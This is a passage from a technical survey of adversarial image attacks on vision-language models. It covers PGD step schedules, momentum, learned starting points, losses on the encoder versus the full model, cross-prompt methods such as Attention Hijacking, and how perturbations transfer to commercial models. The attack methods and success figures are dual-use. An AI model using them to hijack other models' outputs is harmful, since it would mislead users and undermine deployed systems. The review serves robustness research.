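They started with a step size of 1 level for most models and set γ so that it fell tenfold every 100 steps, over 300 steps. At a fixed step size of 1 level, the ratio αT/ε would have been 18.75. With the decay it is about 2.7, and the first 100 steps account for nine-tenths of that total. The last 100 steps can move a pixel value by only about 0.4 of a level, which is less than the half level that rounding can shift it when the image is saved as an 8-bit file.

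In a white-box test on InternVL-2.5, an open model, the full attack succeeded in every trial with the question used during optimisation and in 99.6% of trials with unrelated questions. Without the shrinking step size, the success rates were 90.0% and 74.7%. The test used only this model and one target sentence.

A possible alternative to shrinking the steps is to keep the best image found, as Auto-PGD does, so that a bad last step cannot spoil the result. Doing this with a fixed step size might have recovered some of the lost successes on the original question. The comparison by Wang and colleagues cannot show whether the attack stopped at a bad moment or searched a worse region. A badly timed stop is less likely to explain the much larger loss on unrelated questions, which the attack never tested while running.

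With a bound of 16 levels, Auto-PGD's first step is 32 levels, while the first step in *Attention Hijacking* is 1 level for most models. Both schedules end with tiny steps, and the evidence for ending that way is stronger than for any particular first step size.

### Momentum and Adam

Momentum can also steady the attack. The attack keeps a running total of gradients, in which older ones count for less, and steps along the sign of the total. If the gradient for a pixel value keeps changing sign, its entries largely cancel, while a consistent gradient builds up. Auto-PGD uses a related form of momentum, in which each move is 75% the new step and 25% the previous move.

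Momentum helped on image classifiers. In Croce and Hein's comparison, the fixed-step version of PGD that most often performed best used momentum. On MNIST, PGD reached a significantly lower loss without momentum than with it.

The evidence on vision-language models is much less favourable to momentum. Wang and colleagues compared plain PGD with the momentum iterative method on four open models and two datasets. When they tested the image with the question used in the attack, momentum did better in two of the eight comparisons, worse in five, and equally well in one. Most of these differences were small compared with the variation in the results. On LLaVA-1.5 with one of the datasets, for example, plain PGD succeeded in 66.0% of trials and momentum in 54.2%, with a spread of more than 27 points around each figure.

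Momentum did worse than plain PGD in all eight comparisons that used reworded questions. On InternVL-2.5, momentum raised the success rate from 92.8% to 96.4% with the original question, but lowered it from 34.1% to 19.8% with reworded questions.

They also tested VMA, an attack that uses Adam, an optimiser that scales the step for each pixel value according to its recent gradients. On DeepSeek-VL, VMA succeeded 98.0% of the time and plain PGD 96.4% with the original question, which was the one used to optimise both attacks. With reworded questions, VMA's success rate fell to 19.2% and PGD's to 83.1%. VMA differs from PGD in other ways too, so Adam may not be the whole cause of this gap.

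### Better starting points

A random start contains no information about the target. In *Revisiting CroPA*, Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025) tried a starting point based on the target text for CroPA, an attack that makes a model give the same reply to one image under many different prompts. For each target text, they generated a matching picture with the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. They then used PGD to bring the encoder's features for the original image close to its features for the generated picture, and used the result as CroPA's starting point. If the target text was the name of an animal, for instance, the attack would start from an image whose features already resembled those of a picture of that animal.

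Mittal and colleagues report that this starting point raised success rates and reduced the number of steps CroPA needed. It added 20 to 25 seconds per image, which is small compared with the more than six hours CroPA took for 50 images. However, finding the starting point also requires optimisation, so counting only CroPA's steps would understate the computation the method needs.

Shahgir and colleagues moved that work into training. Their generator, SPARK, is a small neural network that learns from many image pairs how to turn an original image and a target image into a perturbation. It receives the original image, the target's features from three surrogate encoders, and the current perturbation, and it proposes an update. The same network runs four times in a row:

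h⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = h⁽ᵏ⁾ + G(x, z, tanh h⁽ᵏ⁾, k),  δ⁽ᵏ⁾ = ε · tanh h⁽ᵏ⁾

Here G is the network, x is the original image, z is the target's features, and h is an array of unrestricted numbers. Tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so the perturbation δ always stays inside the bound without an ε clip. SPARK trained on 50,400 pairs of ImageNet photographs. Once trained, it computes no gradients, and its four passes require less than 1% of the computation of 300 PRAFAttack steps.

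On their own, SPARK's perturbations succeeded on an average of 53.4% of image pairs across the six open victim models. The table shows the results of starting PRAFAttack from them, with the same bound of 16 levels and the same test pairs.

| Steps of PRAFAttack | Random start | Start from SPARK |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | – | 63.4% |
| 300 | 61.6% | 69.0% |
| 600 | 66.8% | 70.2% |

Fifty steps from the learned start did slightly better than 300 from a random one. But learning that start took as much computation as about 230,000 full PRAFAttack runs, so replacing 300 steps with 50 would save computation overall only after roughly 280,000 images. For a more compute-intensive version of PRAFAttack that uses five surrogates, Shahgir and colleagues put the break-even point at about 22,000 images. The method therefore suits someone protecting a very large collection of images better than someone altering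 a few.

Part of the benefit of the learned start is that it begins further along, and its lead over a random start fell from 7.4 percentage points at 300 steps to 3.4 at 600. When Shahgir and colleagues pooled three test sets, for a total of 3,000 image pairs, the advantage at 600 steps was no longer statistically significant for two of the six victim models after correction for multiple tests. However, 600 steps from a random start did worse than 300 from the learned one.

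A learned start might improve transfer without reaching a higher loss on the surrogates, because two perturbations with the same surrogate loss could still differ in how well they transfer. Mądry and colleagues' restarts on small classifiers suggested that different starts lead to local maxima with similar loss, in which case a good start should only save time. However, they measured the loss on the network under attack, not how well perturbations transferred from surrogates.

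### Whether long runs overfit the surrogate

In a transfer attack, PGD lowers a loss on the surrogates, but the attacker wants to succeed on the victim. Both should improve early in the run. Later steps might only exploit peculiarities of the surrogates, so success on the victim could stall or even fall while the surrogate loss keeps improving. This would be overfitting, as when a classifier memorises its training images.

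PRAFAttack kept improving up to 600 steps. On the pooled 3,000 pairs, going from 300 to 600 steps from a random start raised success on all six victims, by 4.4 to 7.4 percentage points. At the smaller bound of 8 levels, average success on the main test set also rose, from 22.5% to 25.0%. Shahgir and colleagues add that the original work on PRAFAttack found improvements beyond 1,000 iterations.

From the learned start, the same doubling added much less, between 0.3 and 3.9 points depending on the victim. MPCAttack and MAttack-V2 also levelled off fairly early when they started from SPARK's perturbations. Levelling off is weak evidence of overfitting, because an attack close to its best possible performance should also level off. A drop in transfer while the surrogate loss kept improving would be much stronger evidence.

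A lower surrogate loss can come with worse transfer. Shahgir and colleagues trained a larger version of SPARK with a separate network for each of the four passes, which increased its parameters from 9.8 million to 39.1 million. It reached a lower loss on the surrogates, even for image pairs it had not trained on, but its success rate on the victim models fell from 53.4% to 50.8%. They suggest that the larger version overfitted to the surrogate encoders. This result came from enlarging the generator, so a long PGD run on a single image may behave differently.

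The results of momentum and VMA on reworded questions suggest the same, although they concern transfer between questions on one model. For transfer between models, 600 steps were evidently not too many for PRAFAttack, but they may be too many for an attack with a single surrogate, which has no other encoders to keep it from exploiting that surrogate's peculiarities. Measuring success on the victim at several points during the run would test this directly, since the surrogate loss alone cannot show when transfer has stopped improving.

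## How the perturbation changes the answer when the weights are known

PGD works with any loss that has a gradient, so an attacker who has the weights must decide what the loss should measure. Most attacks on vision-language models use one of two kinds of loss. End-to-end attacks measure the probability of the answer's words, and the gradient passes back through the language model, the connector and the vision encoder. Encoder-only attacks measure the vision encoder's features and don't use the connector or the language model.

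### A loss on the words of the answer

Write q for the user's question and y₁ … y_N for the tokens of a chosen answer. The end-to-end loss is

L_answer(δ) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x + δ, q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

A targeted attack lowers this sum. An untargeted attack puts a correct answer in place of the chosen one and raises the sum.

The tokens before yₜ in this formula come from the chosen answer, even if the model would have written something else. Wang and colleagues explain that this method, called teacher forcing, lets the attacker score every token at once, whereas using the model's own output would require backpropagating through each generated token in turn. Teacher forcing suits a targeted attack because if each target token is the most probable one after those before it, a model that always picks the most probable token will write the whole target sentence.

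In 2023, Schlarmann and Hein used end-to-end attacks against OpenFlamingo, an open version of Flamingo. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025), changing each pixel value by at most one level was enough to control the model's captions, and the target captions included fake news.

The untargeted version makes one correct caption less probable, but the model can still describe the same scene in other words. Mei and colleagues compared captions from LLaVA-1.5 after an end-to-end Auto-PGD attack with captions after their own encoder-only attack. The end-to-end captions were wrong but often kept part of the original, such as the phrase "in the water", while the encoder-only captions were unrelated to the picture.

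### A loss on the image's features

An encoder-only attack compares two sets of features. Write f(x) for the patch features of an image x. The untargeted and targeted versions are

minimise cos( f(x + δ), f(x) )  and  maximise cos( f(x + δ), f(x_target) )

The first pushes the image's features away from their clean values, and the second pulls them towards the features of another image. Neither formula contains a question or an answer. Mei and colleagues use the first. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) use both, but replace the cosine with the mean squared difference between the features.

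The choice of distance can greatly change the attack's effect. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 115.5 on COCO captions with clean images. At a bound of 2 levels, Mei and colleagues' attack cut the score to 10.8 with cosine similarity, but only to 46.9 with Euclidean distance. They suggest that a Euclidean loss can concentrate the change in a few feature dimensions to which the connector is insensitive. Cosine similarity depends on the direction of the features, not their length, so an attack cannot improve this loss just by making the features larger.

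### What the language model adds to the cost

The vision encoder is a small part of most vision-language models. In the four that Zini and colleagues attacked, it held between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, their encoder-only attack took about 100 seconds per image on one H100 graphics card, while an attack through the full model ran for more than 20 minutes without succeeding. But Qwen2.5-VL may be an unusually hard case. Wang and colleagues used end-to-end PGD to force an exact sentence at a bound of 16 levels, and succeeded in 26.8% of trials on the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL and 69.2% on LLaVA-1.5.

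Mei and colleagues made a fuller comparison on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The "ensemble" in the table is Schlarmann and Hein's attack. The hours are for a whole dataset, and those for the end-to-end attacks are estimates scaled up from a subset.

| Attack | COCO captions (CIDEr) | Hours | TextVQA (accuracy) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 1.3 | 37.1% | 0.4 |
| Auto-PGD, end-to-end | 13.1 | 25.5 | 8.1% | 22.7 |
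| Ensemble, end-to-end | 3.1 | 41.9 | 0.0% | 37.8 |
| Mei and colleagues, encoder-only, 4 levels | 7.1 | 8.5 | 10.1% | 6.7 |

The encoder-only attack took between a third and a sixth of the time. Mei and colleagues report a saving of about eightfold over the ensemble, but for a version of their attack with half as many steps and twice the bound. The ensemble needed more computation but did the most damage on both datasets.

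Extending an encoder-only attack to the language model helped much less. Mei and colleagues disturbed the language model's hidden states, the vectors inside its layers, along with the encoder's features. At 4 levels, this changed the Flickr30k captioning score from 6.3 to 5.4 and the COCO score from 7.1 to 7.3, and it nearly quadrupled the running time.

### Dependence on the task

An attacker optimizes an end-to-end perturbation for a particular question and answer. Using LLaVA-1.5-7B again, Mei and colleagues made Auto-PGD images for one task and tested them on others. VQAv2 is a large set of questions about photographs, and the questions in OK-VQA also need outside knowledge.

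| Task used to make the image | COCO captions (CIDEr) | VQAv2 (accuracy) | OK-VQA (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 74.5% | 58.9% |
| COCO captions | 13.1 | 45.9% | 25.7% |
| VQAv2 | 58.5 | 25.3% | 41.7% |
| OK-VQA | 43.8 | 53.3% | 14.6% |
| None (encoder-only) | 7.1 | 38.4% | 21.9% |

The end-to-end attack was stronger than the encoder-only attack on both question-answering sets when the task matched, but weaker in every case when the task changed. The encoder-only attack is therefore the better choice for someone who wants to disrupt a model without knowing what users will ask, and it also takes less compute.

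### Precision of control

An encoder-only attack ignores the output text, so the attacker cannot choose the model's exact words. The attack can make the image's features resemble those of an ambulance, and if it works, the model will describe an ambulance. An end-to-end attack can target a specific sentence and make the model produce it exactly.

The perturbation often does not change the answer. Zini and colleagues randomly paired 1,000 ImageNet photographs with other photographs and ran 50 steps on each pair. They used a small language model to judge whether the new description matched the target image or, in the untargeted test, whether it differed from the original description. Their bounds of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 are about 13, 26 and 51 pixel levels, all larger than the usual 8.

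| Model | Untargeted, 13 levels | Targeted, 13 levels | Targeted, 26 levels | Targeted, 51 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8% | 41.2% | 47.1% | 45.9% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8% | 26.4% | 27.7% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7% | 9.2% | 20.9% | 25.0% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

These targeted rates are low for an attacker with exact gradients. Zini and colleagues conclude that Phi-3.5-Vision is highly robust to targeted attacks, but the attack itself may be at fault. Quadrupling the bound changed the success rate by less than five points on three of the four models, as expected if the perturbations did not grow with the bound. Zini and colleagues name a sign-based method, but their printed algorithm subtracts the raw gradient, whose entries can be tiny, and they do not give the step size. A run with a documented step size and more iterations would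 test Phi-3.5-Vision more fairly.

### From the encoder to the connector

LLaVA's language model uses only the patch features, so an attack on the global feature, which comes from the class token, affects the answer only through its side effects on the patch features.

Mei and colleagues estimated how much gets through. Suppose that an attack moves the class token by some amount, and that every token in a layer draws about equally on all the others. With n patches, each patch feature then moves by at most about 3/n of that amount. The combined size of n such changes is √n times as large, which gives

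(change in patch features) / (change in class token) ≤ about 3/√n

For 256 patches this is 3/16, or about 0.19. The derivation covers a single attention layer and sets the norm of one weight matrix to about 1. Mei and colleagues measured that norm as 1.23 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which would raise the numerator from 3 to about 4. Attention in a trained encoder is also far from uniform, so the formula gives a reason to expect weak leakage but doesn't measure it.

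Their experiments on LLaVA support this. At 2 levels on COCO, the captioning score of LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 115.5 to 43.6 when the class token was attacked, to 22.0 when both kinds of feature were attacked, and to 10.8 when only the patch features were attacked. The advantage was smaller on MiniGPT-4, which has a Q-former between its encoder and its language model. The two attacks were about equally strong on that model at 8 levels, and which was stronger depended on the captioning metric.

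The disturbed features then go through the connector. If the connector is a single matrix W, as in the original LLaVA, a change Δz in the patch features becomes a change ΔzW in the vectors that the language model receives, and

‖ΔzW‖ ≥ σ_min(W) · ‖Δz‖

where σ_min(W), the smallest singular value of W, is the least by which W can stretch any vector. Mei and colleagues measured about 0.597 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, so a feature change of size 10 would leave the connector with a size of at least 6. Such a connector cannot filter the attack out. The guarantee is possible because W maps 1,024 dimensions into 4,096, which leaves room to keep every direction distinct.

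LLaVA-1.5's connector has two layers with a nonlinear step between them, so the proof does not strictly apply to the model that was measured. The proof also doesn't show whether the change will affect the language model's output. OpenFlamingo's connector differs even more from the one the proof assumes, yet the attack lowered the model's COCO score from 79.7 to 3.7 at a bound of 4 levels.

### Inside the language model

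Attention weights describe how much each generated token draws on each earlier token, so they give some idea of what the language model does with the disturbed vectors. Wang and colleagues tracked these weights in InternVL-2.5-8B while PGD lowered the end-to-end loss. In some middle-layer heads (attention units that work in parallel), the answer's tokens gradually drew more on the image and less on the question. The weights in other heads hardly changed.

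The loss has no term that rewards this shift, but the shift makes sense because the attacker can change only the image, and the image can control the answer only to the extent that the answer depends on it.

How much a model relies on the image may also differ between tasks. Mei and colleagues found that LLaVA's output tokens gave image tokens an average attention weight of 0.10 when captioning and 0.08 when answering VQAv2 questions. Instruction tokens received averages of 0.35 when captioning and 0.47 when answering questions. They think this is why their attack hurts captioning more than question answering.

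### Damage by task and size of bound

The next table gives Mei and colleagues' main results, averaged over OpenFlamingo-9B and the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5. They attacked 500 images from each dataset but took the clean scores from the full datasets. POPE tests whether a model can tell if a named object is in the picture, and its F1 score falls when the model misses objects or reports ones that aren't there.

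| Task | Measure | Clean | 2 levels | 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, COCO | CIDEr | 104.8 | 9.8 | 5.8 |
| Captions, Flickr30k | CIDEr | 71.6 | 9.5 | 5.1 |
| Reading text in images, TextVQA | Accuracy | 33.3% | 12.9% | 8.1% |
| General questions, VQAv2 | Accuracy | 66.2% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Presence of objects, POPE | F1 | 78.1 | 51.9 | 49.0 |

A bound of 2 levels removed about 90% of the COCO captioning score, so doubling the bound to 4 levels could not double the damage. VQAv2 accuracy fell by less than half even at 4 levels.

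The difference in attention may explain why VQAv2 scores fell less than captioning scores, but guessing is a simpler explanation. Many VQAv2 questions have yes-or-no or obvious answers, so a model will still get some right without useful information from the image, whereas a caption produced that way scores close to zero. TextVQA helps to separate the two explanations because it is also question answering, but its answers are much harder to guess. Accuracy on TextVQA fell by 76%, closer to the captioning result than to VQAv2's 45%.

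CLIP can also classify images without a language model, by comparing an image with the names of the possible labels. Mei and colleagues attacked a small version, CLIP-B/32, on twelve classification datasets where its average accuracy was 58.8%. The patch-feature attack lowered that to 7.3% at 4 levels and 4.1% at 8. An attack that used the labels lowered it to 1.3% at 4 levels, so the task-specific attack was stronger here, as it was on the language tasks.

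Fox and colleagues tested much larger bounds but found much less damage. They ran untargeted end-to-end PGD on 500 VQAv2 questions against LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, a Meta model that feeds image features into the language model through extra cross-attention layers.

| Bound in levels | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
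| 16 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

(The clean accuracy for Llama was 41.6% in the run at 255 levels.)

They conclude that Llama 3.2 Vision loses less accuracy than LLaVA under attack and may be more robust, perhaps because of its architecture or its larger training set. There are good reasons to doubt this. A bound of 128 levels contains every perturbation that a bound of 8 allows, so a strong attack should never do less damage at 128, but on Llama this one did. At 255 levels the attacker can replace the whole picture, yet LLaVA still answered half the questions correctly. Mei and colleagues' attack cut the same LLaVA model's score on VQAv2 from 75.6% to 37.6% at only 4 levels. The two groups score answers differently, but that hardly explains such a large gap.

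The settings are a more likely cause. Fox and colleagues used only five steps at the smallest bound and 30 at the largest, and the loss in their update formula depends on the image and the question but not on a correct answer. Llama's clean accuracy was also far below the 75.2% that Meta reports, which they attribute mostly to their own set-up. A model that already gets most questions wrong has fewer correct answers to lose. Their results show that both models are vulnerable but don't establish which is more vulnerable.

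### Random noise as a control

Accuracy could drop under PGD because the model handles any grainy image poorly. Adding random noise of the same size and checking whether the answers stay the same would rule this out if they do. Neither Mei and colleagues nor Zini and colleagues report such a test.

The nearest substitute is *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile*, in which Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied visual chain-of-thought. With this method, a model picks out the region of the image that matters for the question, crops it, and then answers from the crop and the full image together. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B with and without this step, using PGD on the vision encoder at bounds from 1 to 8 levels, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation between 0.08 and 0.38 of the pixel range (about 20 to 97 levels).

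| Dataset | Method | Clean | Gaussian noise | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCaps (images with text) | Direct answer | 52.0% | 50.0% | 19.0% |
| | Visual chain-of-thought | 61.6% | 50.5% | 19.0% |
| SROIE (receipts) | Direct answer | 9.0% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| | Visual chain-of-thought | 33.0% | 24.0% | 9.0% |
| DocVQA (documents) | Direct answer | 17.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% |
| | Visual chain-of-thought | 21.0% | 26.4% | 14.0% |
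| CUB (birds) | Direct answer | 58.0% | 64.0% | 54.0% |
| | Visual chain-of-thought | 76.0% | 66.0% | 74.0% |

Even the weakest noise had a typical size more than twice the largest PGD bound, which strengthens the comparison. On TextCaps, this noise lowered LLaVA's score by 2 points when the model answered directly, while the much smaller PGD perturbation lowered it by 33. The damage on that dataset clearly comes from the direction of the changes.

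On the CUB bird questions, by contrast, PGD had little effect, and with visual chain-of-thought the noise did more harm than PGD. All the CUB accuracies are even numbers, which suggests a sample of about 50 questions, so a four-point change could come from just two answers. The clean scores on SROIE and DocVQA are also too low to show much of an effect, at least for direct answers.

Xu and colleagues' title refers to the average over twelve kinds of disturbance, most of them ordinary ones such as blur. On average, accuracy fell by 26.3% of its clean value with visual chain-of-thought and by 18.6% without it. They attribute the difference to the crop, because accuracy fell more as the model's choice of region got worse. But under PGD alone, across two models and four datasets, the relative drop was larger with visual chain-of-thought in four cases and smaller in the other four.

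Targeted attacks also need a control, and the clean image is often enough. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues asked about objects in pictures and tried to make the model reply "No, there is nothing in the image". Unaltered images already met the success criterion 22% of the time. At 16 levels, PGD raised this to 100% for the question used in the attack but only to 39.6% for other questions, so the attack accounts for less than half of the second figure.

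### The plateau at 8 levels

Mei and colleagues raised the bound step by step and found that the damage to LLaVA's COCO and TextVQA scores stopped growing once the bound reached about 8 levels. They hypothesize, but did not test, that a gap between the encoder's output and the connector's output limits how much of the disturbance reaches the language model.

This fits poorly with their other findings. Their result on the connector implies that a larger change in the features forces a larger change in the connector's output, at least when the connector is a single matrix. In their measurements, both changes grew as the bound increased. It seems more natural to look for the explanation after the connector or in the scoring.

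The simplest explanation is that the score could hardly fall any further. The COCO score had already dropped from 115.5 to 7.1 at 4 levels. Once a caption has nothing to do with the picture, pushing the features further away cannot make it more wrong. Zini and colleagues' untargeted attacks were close to a similar limit, with success rates of at least 93% at their smallest bound. TextVQA is a little less clear because about 9% of its questions still got a correct answer at 8 levels, but some of those may be lucky guesses or questions that contain their own answer.

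If this is right, the plateau is specific to untargeted white-box attacks, and it gives no reason to think that attackers can never benefit from a bound above 8 levels. A larger bound could help more when the attack has a harder goal.

### One image, many questions

An attacker who wants one exact reply has to use the end-to-end loss, which depends on a specific question. Someone who posts an altered image online cannot know what people will ask about it.

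The obvious remedy is to average the loss over many questions. CroPA, the cross-prompt attack that Luo and colleagues published in 2024, goes further and adjusts the question as well. It adds a second perturbation η to the vectors that represent the prompt's words, and solves

min_δ max_η L_answer(x + δ, q + η),  with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The image perturbation δ makes the target reply more probable, while the prompt perturbation η makes it less probable. The image is therefore optimized against steadily harder prompts. Afterwards the attacker discards η and keeps only the image, which should work with ordinary prompts that were not used in the optimization. The structure is the same as in Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, except that here the attacker seeks robustness.

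Mittal and colleagues repeated the work in 2025 and confirmed the main claim that CroPA's images carry over to new prompts better than those from the simpler methods it was designed to improve. CroPA takes a lot of compute because every step needs gradients through the whole language model.

Wang and colleagues took a different route, based on the attention shift that they had seen during PGD. When they paired a finished image with a new question, the attack still worked in cases where the answer's tokens kept drawing mainly on the image. It failed where that pattern broke down. Their method, Attention Hijacking, adds a term to the loss that rewards the pattern directly:

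L = L_answer + λ Σ max( 0, r − A_image / (A_text + τ) )²

A_image is the average attention that an answer token gives to each image token, A_text is the same for the text tokens, and τ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The sum runs over the answer's tokens and a random 40% of the attention heads. With r = 1.5, the penalty is zero once the average image token gets 1.5 times as much attention as the average text token. This ratio is per token, so with LLaVA's 576 image tokens and a 20-token prompt, the image as a whole would get about 43 times as much attention as the text.

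The experiment tested the method at 16 levels with five target replies. For each image, the test questions included the original, five rewordings of it, and five questions unrelated to the image. Success again required an exact match.

| Model | Attack | Same question | Reworded | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | PGD | 69.2% | 52.0% | 23.8% |
| | Attention Hijacking | 98.0% | 86.0% | 67.4% |
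| InternVL-2.5-8B | PGD | 92.8% | 34.1% | 3.5% |
| | Attention Hijacking | 97.8% | 97.1% | 95.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | PGD | 26.8% | 12.2% | 1.6% |
| | Attention Hijacking | 88.0% | 79.0% | 66.2% |

Plain PGD on InternVL-2.5 almost always succeeds on the question used in the attack but nearly always fails on an unrelated one. Unrelated questions are the hardest to attack because the model can answer many of them from the text alone, so it relies little on the image.

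The full method also shrinks the step size and trains on several versions of the question, so the gains in the table do not all come from attention. Wang and colleagues removed the parts one at a time on InternVL-2.5, using a single target reply. Without the extra versions of the question, success on unrelated questions fell from 99.6% to 96.0%. Without the attention term, it fell to 14.0%, although success on reworded questions stayed at 90.7%. Observing attention during PGD could show only a correlation between image-dominated attention and success. The removal test is better evidence that this attention pattern helps cause the transfer, at least on this model.

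## Why perturbations carry over to other models, and what strengthens the effect

Transfer is harder to explain than a white-box attack, in which PGD changes the answer of the same model whose gradient it follows. A surrogate's gradient depends on the surrogate's own weights, while the victim may have a different architecture, different training data and a language model that the surrogate lacks. When a targeted attack transfers, the victim also makes the specific mistake the attacker chose, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

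How similar the original and target images were to begin with explains very little about whether an attack transfers. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, compared successes and failures of their attack, IAU-FOA, on six commercial models. The CLIP similarity between the two images averaged 0.475 for successful attacks and 0.466 for failed ones.

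### When a surrogate's gradient helps on the victim

Suppose a score measures how closely the victim's reading of an image matches the target. Write v for the gradient of that score and s for the gradient of a similar score on the surrogate. A small step αd changes the victim's score by about α Σᵢ vᵢdᵢ. If the attacker steps along the surrogate's gradient, so that d = s, the step helps on the victim when

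Σᵢ vᵢsᵢ > 0

This sum is the inner product of the two gradients, and it is positive when the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. PGD keeps only the signs of s, so its condition is slightly different:

Σᵢ vᵢ · sign(sᵢ) > 0

One of the two conditions can hold without the other. With s = (10, −1, −1) and v = (1, 1, 1), the inner product is 8, but the sign step changes the victim's score by −α. The surrogate's gradient has the correct sign for the pixel value where it is largest and the wrong sign for the other two, and the sign step gives all three the same weight.

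Even very weak agreement can be useful. Suppose an image has 150,528 values, every entry of v has the same size, and the surrogate gets 52% of the signs right. The surrogate's step then achieves 4% of the gain of a white-box step. Random changes of the same size would typically achieve about 0.26%, so the surrogate's step gains about 15 times as much, even though the two gradients look almost unrelated. An attack can repeat such steps hundreds of times.

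These conditions hold only near the current image. Over a longer step, the straight-line estimate can be wrong by up to ½Lα²‖d‖², where L limits how fast the victim's gradient can change. A smoother victim therefore lets the attacker go further in a useful direction. The surrogate's smoothness should matter too. If its gradient changes sharply with tiny changes to the image, most of it reflects local irregularities that another network is unlikely to share. Jia and colleagues cite earlier work that ties transfer to similar gradients and smooth models, but outsiders can't check this on closed commercial models because they can't compute the gradients.

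### Shared features or shared training

The first-order condition specifies when a step transfers, but it doesn't explain why the gradients of separate networks would agree. One explanation is that networks trained to recognise the same things rely on the same visual features, because those features are good predictors. A perturbation that adds some of the target's features would then affect many models. A narrower explanation is that most vision-language models use CLIP or a close relative, trained on overlapping collections of web images, so the surrogate and the victim are nearly copies of each other.

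Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, found some support for the first explanation by studying failed attacks. Perturbations from earlier attacks that had failed on commercial models looked like uniform noise, without recognisable detail from the target. The models' responses often indicated that something was wrong with the images. GPT-4o used vague words such as "blurry" or "abstract" for between 6% and 21% of the failed images, and Gemini 2.0 did so for between 45% and 76%. Li and colleagues concluded that a perturbation needs clear detail from the target, and built their own attack, M-Attack, to supply it.

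As part of their evidence, they compare the distribution of the perturbation's values with a uniform distribution. This comparison cannot show whether the perturbation contains detail, because shuffling its pixels would destroy any detail but leave the distribution unchanged. Their pictures of the perturbations are better evidence.

Comparing encoders from different families helps separate the effect of shared features from that of shared training. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, made perturbations on each of ten encoders and scored how well they carried over to the other nine. When the victim was a CLIP encoder, their figures average 0.44 for CLIP surrogates and 0.32 for surrogates from the DINOv2 family, which was trained on images without captions. When the victim was a DINOv2 encoder, DINOv2 surrogates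 averaged 0.35 and CLIP surrogates 0.17. Perturbations therefore carried over better within a family, but they also carried over between families to some extent.

The same figures allow a rough comparison between the effects of shared training data and shared patch size. When the victim was OpenAI's CLIP encoder with 32-pixel patches, the best surrogate was another 32-pixel encoder trained on the public LAION data, at 0.58. OpenAI's own encoders with 16-pixel and 14-pixel patches reached only 0.37 and 0.34. The pattern was the same when the LAION-trained 32-pixel encoder was the victim. It did not hold for victims with smaller patches, and for some of them shared training data mattered more. The two data sources are also not fully independent, because OpenAI's CLIP was used to help filter LAION.

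Zhao, Li and colleagues also attacked three commercial models from 2024 and 2025, using pairs of surrogates that shared a patch size. Like Li and colleagues, they counted a similarity score of 0.3 or more as a success. Jia and colleagues required 0.5.

| Surrogate pair | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two DINOv2 encoders, 14-pixel patches | 91% | 5% | 81% |
| Two CLIP encoders, 14-pixel patches | 94% | 6% | 92% |
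| Two CLIP encoders, 16-pixel patches | 96% | 16% | 91% |
| Two CLIP encoders, 32-pixel patches | 79% | 70% | 59% |

The first row is evidence that transfer does not depend on CLIP-style training. DINOv2 was not trained to match images with captions, yet perturbations made on two DINOv2 encoders worked on GPT-4o nearly as often as those made on CLIP encoders.

On Claude 3.7, by contrast, patch size predicted success far better than family did. This may be because its encoder uses large patches, but Anthropic has not published the design. A perturbation made on large patches may also have a coarser pattern, which is more likely to survive any resizing by the service.

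### Averaging over several surrogates

If each surrogate's gradient contains a part shared with other networks and a part specific to that surrogate, averaging several gradients should preserve the shared part and cancel much of the rest. Attacks usually optimize the average cosine similarity to the target across all the surrogates, so a perturbation that works on only one encoder no longer scores well.

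Li and colleagues report that using a single encoder instead of three reduced M-Attack's success by about 40%. They also removed the encoders one at a time:

| Surrogates | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| Without the 16-pixel CLIP | 85% | 76% | 17% |
| Without the 32-pixel CLIP | 91% | 81% | 3% |
| Without the 14-pixel LAION-trained CLIP | 66% | 39% | 17% |

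The encoder that mattered most for GPT-4o and Gemini was not the one that mattered most for Claude. Claude again depended on large patches, but the two papers come from the same group, so this is not fully independent confirmation. An ensemble may therefore help because an attacker who doesn't know which encoder resembles the victim's has a better chance of including one that does, rather than because the encoders' quirks cancel out.

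Using dissimilar surrogates can improve transfer considerably. Zhao, Li and colleagues first used four CLIP encoders, then added a DINOv2 encoder and InternVL3-1B, a small open vision-language model. The attack's success rate rose from 60% to 73% on GPT-6 Astra and from 61% to 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol, both OpenAI models from 2026.

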